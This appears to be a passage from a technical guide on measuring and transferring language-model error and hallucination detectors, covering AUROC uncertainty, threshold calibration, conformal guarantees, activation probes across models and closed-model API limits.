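Suppose a detector has an AUROC of 0.70 on 100 wrong and 100 right answers. Q₁ is 0.538 and Q₂ is 0.576, so the numerator is about 13.57. Dividing by 10,000 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.037. The 95 per cent range extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 0.63 to 0.77. The detector is clearly better than guessing, but it could be mediocre or fairly good.

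| Wrong answers | Right answers | Standard error | 95% range for an AUROC of 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 25 | 0.074 | 0.55–0.85 |
| 10 | 190 | 0.095 | 0.51–0.89 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.037 | 0.63–0.77 |
| 400 | 400 | 0.018 | 0.66–0.74 |

How precisely AUROC can be estimated depends largely on the size of the rarer class. If a model is wrong 5 per cent of the time, grading 200 answers yields only about 10 errors, which is less informative than grading 25 right and 25 wrong answers. In Liu's results on GSM8K, average token entropy had an AUROC of 0.706 on 500 problems, but the model got only 78 of them wrong. The formula gives a range of 0.64 to 0.77, almost the same as the range Liu found by resampling the data. The 500 graded problems were therefore only slightly more informative than 100 right and 100 wrong answers.

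Comparing two detectors on the same answers needs a slightly different calculation, because both tend to do well or badly on the same sample. The simplest method is to resample the questions many times and compute the difference in AUROC each time. If the two AUROCs each have a standard error of 0.037 and a correlation of 0.5, their difference also has a standard error of 0.037. A gain of 0.05 over plain entropy could then easily be due to chance. Distinguishing a gain that small from chance would take more than 200 answers of each kind.

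### Why the threshold must be reset

A system that declines to answer when confidence is low needs a threshold, and a threshold chosen on one model may fail on a new one even if the detector still ranks right answers above wrong ones. Suppose a detector assigns confidences of 0.95 and 0.85 to one model's two right answers, and 0.70 and 0.60 to its two wrong ones. On a second model, the right answers get 0.99 and 0.97, and the wrong ones get 0.93 and 0.90. The AUROC is 1.0 for both models. A threshold of 0.8 separates the first model's right and wrong answers but accepts all four of the second model's answers.

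*When Should LLMs Reason?* (2026) uses entropy to decide when a model should reason at length. The best threshold was 32 for Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, 39 for Qwen2.5-32B, and 10, 20 or 30 for models that write longer responses. It was therefore the same for some models from different families but different for two sizes of Qwen2.5. The paper warns that these values may not transfer to a new model, and proposes estimating a new threshold from a few examples.

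Changing the questions can also make a threshold wrong. Bakman and colleagues set thresholds on 500 labelled questions from one dataset and tested them on 1,000 questions from TriviaQA. Each threshold was meant to catch a certain share of the wrong answers. If it was meant to catch 80 per cent and caught 65, the error was 0.15. The table gives the average error over all target shares for each dataset used to set the thresholds.

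| Model | Method | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Semantic entropy | 0.035 | 0.065 | 0.073 |
| Llama-3-8B | P(True) | 0.035 | 0.087 | 0.255 |
| Llama-3-8B | Stated confidence | 0.172 | 0.182 | 0.280 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Semantic entropy | 0.060 | 0.029 | 0.045 |
| GPT-4o-mini | P(True) | 0.123 | 0.163 | 0.200 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Stated confidence | 0.084 | 0.131 | 0.142 |

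On Llama, P(True) was as reliable as semantic entropy when the threshold was set on TriviaQA itself, but a threshold set on school mathematics missed its target by 0.255 on average. Only 4 of the 19 methods kept the error below 0.10 for both models and all three datasets. Stated confidence was inaccurate even with matching data, probably because many answers share the same value, and moving the threshold past that value changes the decision for all of them at once.

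### What conformal methods guarantee

Conformal methods set a threshold that mathematically guarantees a limit on the error rate, however poor the underlying score is. Suppose a tester has confidence scores for 99 wrong answers and wants the system to accept no more than 5 per cent of wrong answers. The system then accepts an answer only if its confidence is above the fifth highest of those 99 scores.

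The reasoning depends only on how the answers rank. If a new wrong answer comes from the same source as the other 99, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The system accepts it only if it ranks in the top five, which has a probability of 5 in 100, or possibly less if there are ties.

Conformal prediction, the best-known version, produces a set of answers. For a multiple-choice test, the tester records the probability the model gives to the right option on each of 199 labelled questions. For a new question, the set contains every option whose probability is at least the twentieth lowest recorded value. By the same reasoning, the set contains the right option at least 90 per cent of the time.

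The guarantee assumes exchangeability, which means that the labelled cases and the new ones were equally likely to have come in any order. A new model, a different kind of question or a changed prompt can break this assumption. The guarantee also holds only on average. With one set of 99 wrong answers, the true acceptance rate could easily be 3 or 8 per cent. It may be much higher for hard questions than for easy ones.

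The guarantee doesn't make a poor detector useful either. If the scores are random, the rule accepts 5 per cent of wrong answers and about 5 per cent of right ones, so the accepted answers are no more accurate than the rest. If five or more of the 99 wrong answers have a stated confidence of 100 per cent, no answer can score higher, so the system accepts nothing. Similarly, Liu points out that when all the samples agree, conformal calibration can't recover a difference that the scores don't contain.

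### Moving a trained detector to a new model

A classifier trained on a model's activations often beats behavioural tests on that model, but it is even less likely to work on another. *CHORD* (Deng, Fang and colleagues, 2026) showed this failure to transfer in a pilot study with Llama3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Ministral3-8B. The study trained three kinds of detector on answers to seven benchmarks, then applied each detector to the other two models. All three kinds worked well on the model they were trained on and fell to nearly chance on the others. The models' activation vectors have the same length, so a size mismatch can't explain the drop.

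Alvarez and Baheri (2026), in *Where Does Reasoning Break?*, found the same problem with a detector of mistakes in individual reasoning steps. Its AUROC was about 0.94 on the model it was trained on, but between 0.33 and 0.59 on models from two other families, which was often worse than guessing.

By contrast, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, found that probes for detecting invented names, dates and citations transferred well between five models. A probe's AUROC was usually only 0.02 to 0.04 lower on text from a different model than on text from its own.

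The two results are compatible because the tests transferred different things. In the CHORD pilot, a detector trained on Llama's activations was run on Qwen's. Training produces a different arrangement of information in each model, so the same position in the activation vector can mean different things in the two models. If the third number tracks doubt in Llama but sentence length in Qwen, the detector will treat sentence length as doubt.

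Obeso and colleagues fed the other model's text into the model on which they had trained the probe. A probe trained on Llama therefore still received Llama's activations when Qwen had written the text, and those activations had the same meaning as in training. This method requires an extra run through a second model. It also measures Llama's uncertainty about the text rather than Qwen's uncertainty when writing it, so it may miss errors that both models share.

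Labelled text from one model can also be used to train a probe for another. A Mistral probe trained on labelled text from Llama scored within 0.02 of one trained on Mistral's own text. Someone adopting a new model may therefore be able to train a new probe on the old labelled text, even though the old probe is useless on the new model's activations. But the labels contain errors. Obeso and colleagues produced them with a language model that could search the web, and a human checker agreed with 84 per cent of a sample of 50.

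CHORD is designed to transfer to new models. It uses relations between a model's layers, tokens and parts of the activation vectors, and its training favours patterns that also work on a model left out of that training step. Deng and colleagues trained it on two model families and tested it on a third. The table gives the range, across eight models, of each model's average AUROC on seven benchmarks.

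| Method | Lowest to highest AUROC |
|---|---|
| Ordinary trained detectors | 0.49–0.52 |
| Stated confidence | 0.52–0.55 |
| Perplexity of the answer | 0.64–0.67 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.69–0.72 |
| CHORD | 0.79–0.83 |

CHORD looks like the best of these detectors when a new model's activations are available but labels for its answers aren't. Semantic entropy comes next, and its average varied surprisingly little between model families.

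These results cover new models on familiar benchmarks. When Deng and colleagues kept the model the same and tested on a new benchmark, ordinary trained detectors averaged 0.64 to 0.68 and CHORD averaged 0.78. They did not test a new model and a new benchmark together, the situation many users face.

### A detector that reads the alternatives

Entropy alone can't distinguish a model split between "Sweden" and "Norway" from one split between "big" and "huge". *Gray-Box Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Token Identities* (Goldshtein, Grunbaum and colleagues, 2026) introduces GURI, a detector that also uses the candidate tokens themselves.

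At each step of an answer, GURI receives the ten most probable tokens and their probabilities. It splits every token with one shared tokenizer and gives each piece a fixed random code, so the same word has the same code whichever model produced it. A small network trained on graded answers then combines the codes and probabilities. Random codes worked better than codes based on what another language model had learned about words.

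Across three open-weight models and three sets of questions, GURI's average AUROC was 0.791, compared with 0.721 for a similar detector that used only the probabilities. Goldshtein and colleagues also moved GURI between models without retraining it. It beat the probability-only detector in 17 of 18 transfers, and it beat a simple confidence score from the new model in the same number.

This advantage depended on keeping the task the same. When both the model and the questions changed, GURI did not beat the simple confidence score on average. The grading was also crude, because an answer counted as right if the reference answer appeared anywhere in it. The models had to keep writing until they reached 100 tokens, so a match could come from text after the answer had ended.

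### Combining signals

Two weak detectors can make a better one if they miss different errors. Suppose two scores each have an AUROC of 0.70 and follow bell curves of equal width for right and wrong answers. If the scores are unrelated within each group of answers, their average has an AUROC of 0.77. If their correlation within each group is 0.8, the average reaches only 0.71. If one score is instead no better than guessing and unrelated to the other, the average falls to 0.64. A combination that helps on one model can therefore do worse than a single score on another model where one of its parts fails.

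The measured gains from combining methods vary. Bakman and colleagues found that combining methods notably improved the ranking of answers, and that a simple average could be very effective even with little labelled data. Del and colleagues found that combining stated confidence with agreement between two samples worked better than using agreement among eight samples alone.

Liu's combinations gained much less. On GSM8K, four measures of token entropy together scored 0.724, the same as the best one alone. Adding answer length gave 0.844, slightly below the 0.849 for length alone. On TruthfulQA, Liu combined token entropy with a measure of how much a question resembled others in the dataset. The two were almost unrelated, but both were weak, and together they scored only 0.532. Running the second measure only when the first was inconclusive gave 0.538, and the main benefit was avoiding 57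 per cent of the second measurements.

Another combination on TruthfulQA reached 0.638, up from about 0.60 for token entropy. But its second signal compared each answer with the benchmark's reference answers, which a real user wouldn't have. A tester should check that every signal will be available when the detector is used, and measure the gain on answers not used to choose the weights.

### What closed models reveal

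The interface to a closed model may rule out a test before any question of accuracy arises.

| What the user can obtain | Methods that remain possible |
|---|---|
| Text only | Agreement among samples, semantic entropy by counting, stated confidence, a probe on a separate open model |
| Text and the top token probabilities | Also P(True), approximate token entropy and GURI |
| All token probabilities and control of every prompt token | Also the in-context copying test as published |
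| Internal activations | Also probes on the model itself and CHORD |

Goldshtein and colleagues obtained the ten most probable tokens at each step from OpenAI's GPT-4.1. GURI's average AUROC on this model was 0.718, compared with 0.674 for the probability-only detector. GURI scored higher on two sets of questions and slightly lower on TriviaQA. They note that some commercial interfaces don't provide candidate tokens and their probabilities. Access to GPT-4.1's probabilities also doesn't guarantee access to those of newer models, so a user has to check the exact model's interface.

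Ten probabilities may not be enough to compute entropy accurately. Suppose they add up to 0.9 and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. The missing 0.1 could belong to a few tokens or be spread over all the rest. The entropy differs by roughly 1.5 bits between these two cases, which is more than the one-bit width of the entropy bands in the copying experiments.

The copying test is also harder to run through a chat interface, because the provider's software normally adds the special tokens and the user can't choose the separator. A user can still put a hint in an ordinary message and count how often sampled answers repeat it, but this differs from the test that worked on LLaMA and needs its own validation.

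An outside probe of the kind Obeso and colleagues trained needs only the text, so it can still be used when nothing else is available. They tested such probes on text from open models, and every probe did worse on text from larger models than on text from smaller ones. A small open model may lack the knowledge to check text from a much stronger closed one.

### When to repeat the checks

A new checkpoint or round of post-training can change a detector's results even if the model keeps its name. In Liu's experiments, post-training sharply raised the single-cluster rate of Qwen3-14B, and preference training lowered the token entropy of a Mistral model. An entropy threshold set before the preference training would probably have flagged far fewer answers afterwards, whether or not the model had become more accurate.

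Compressing a model to use less memory can change how much its answers vary, as can changing the sampling temperature or system prompt. Users of a closed model should request a fixed version if the provider offers one, because an update could otherwise change the detector's scores without warning.

Repeating the checks takes less work than the first round, because the hint sentences, test questions and answer key can stay the same. The tester reruns the label-free checks first and compares the spread of scores with the previous version's. A clear change is reason to stop using the old threshold immediately. If the spread has not changed, the new model's answers still need grading, because a model can get different questions wrong while its scores look the same.
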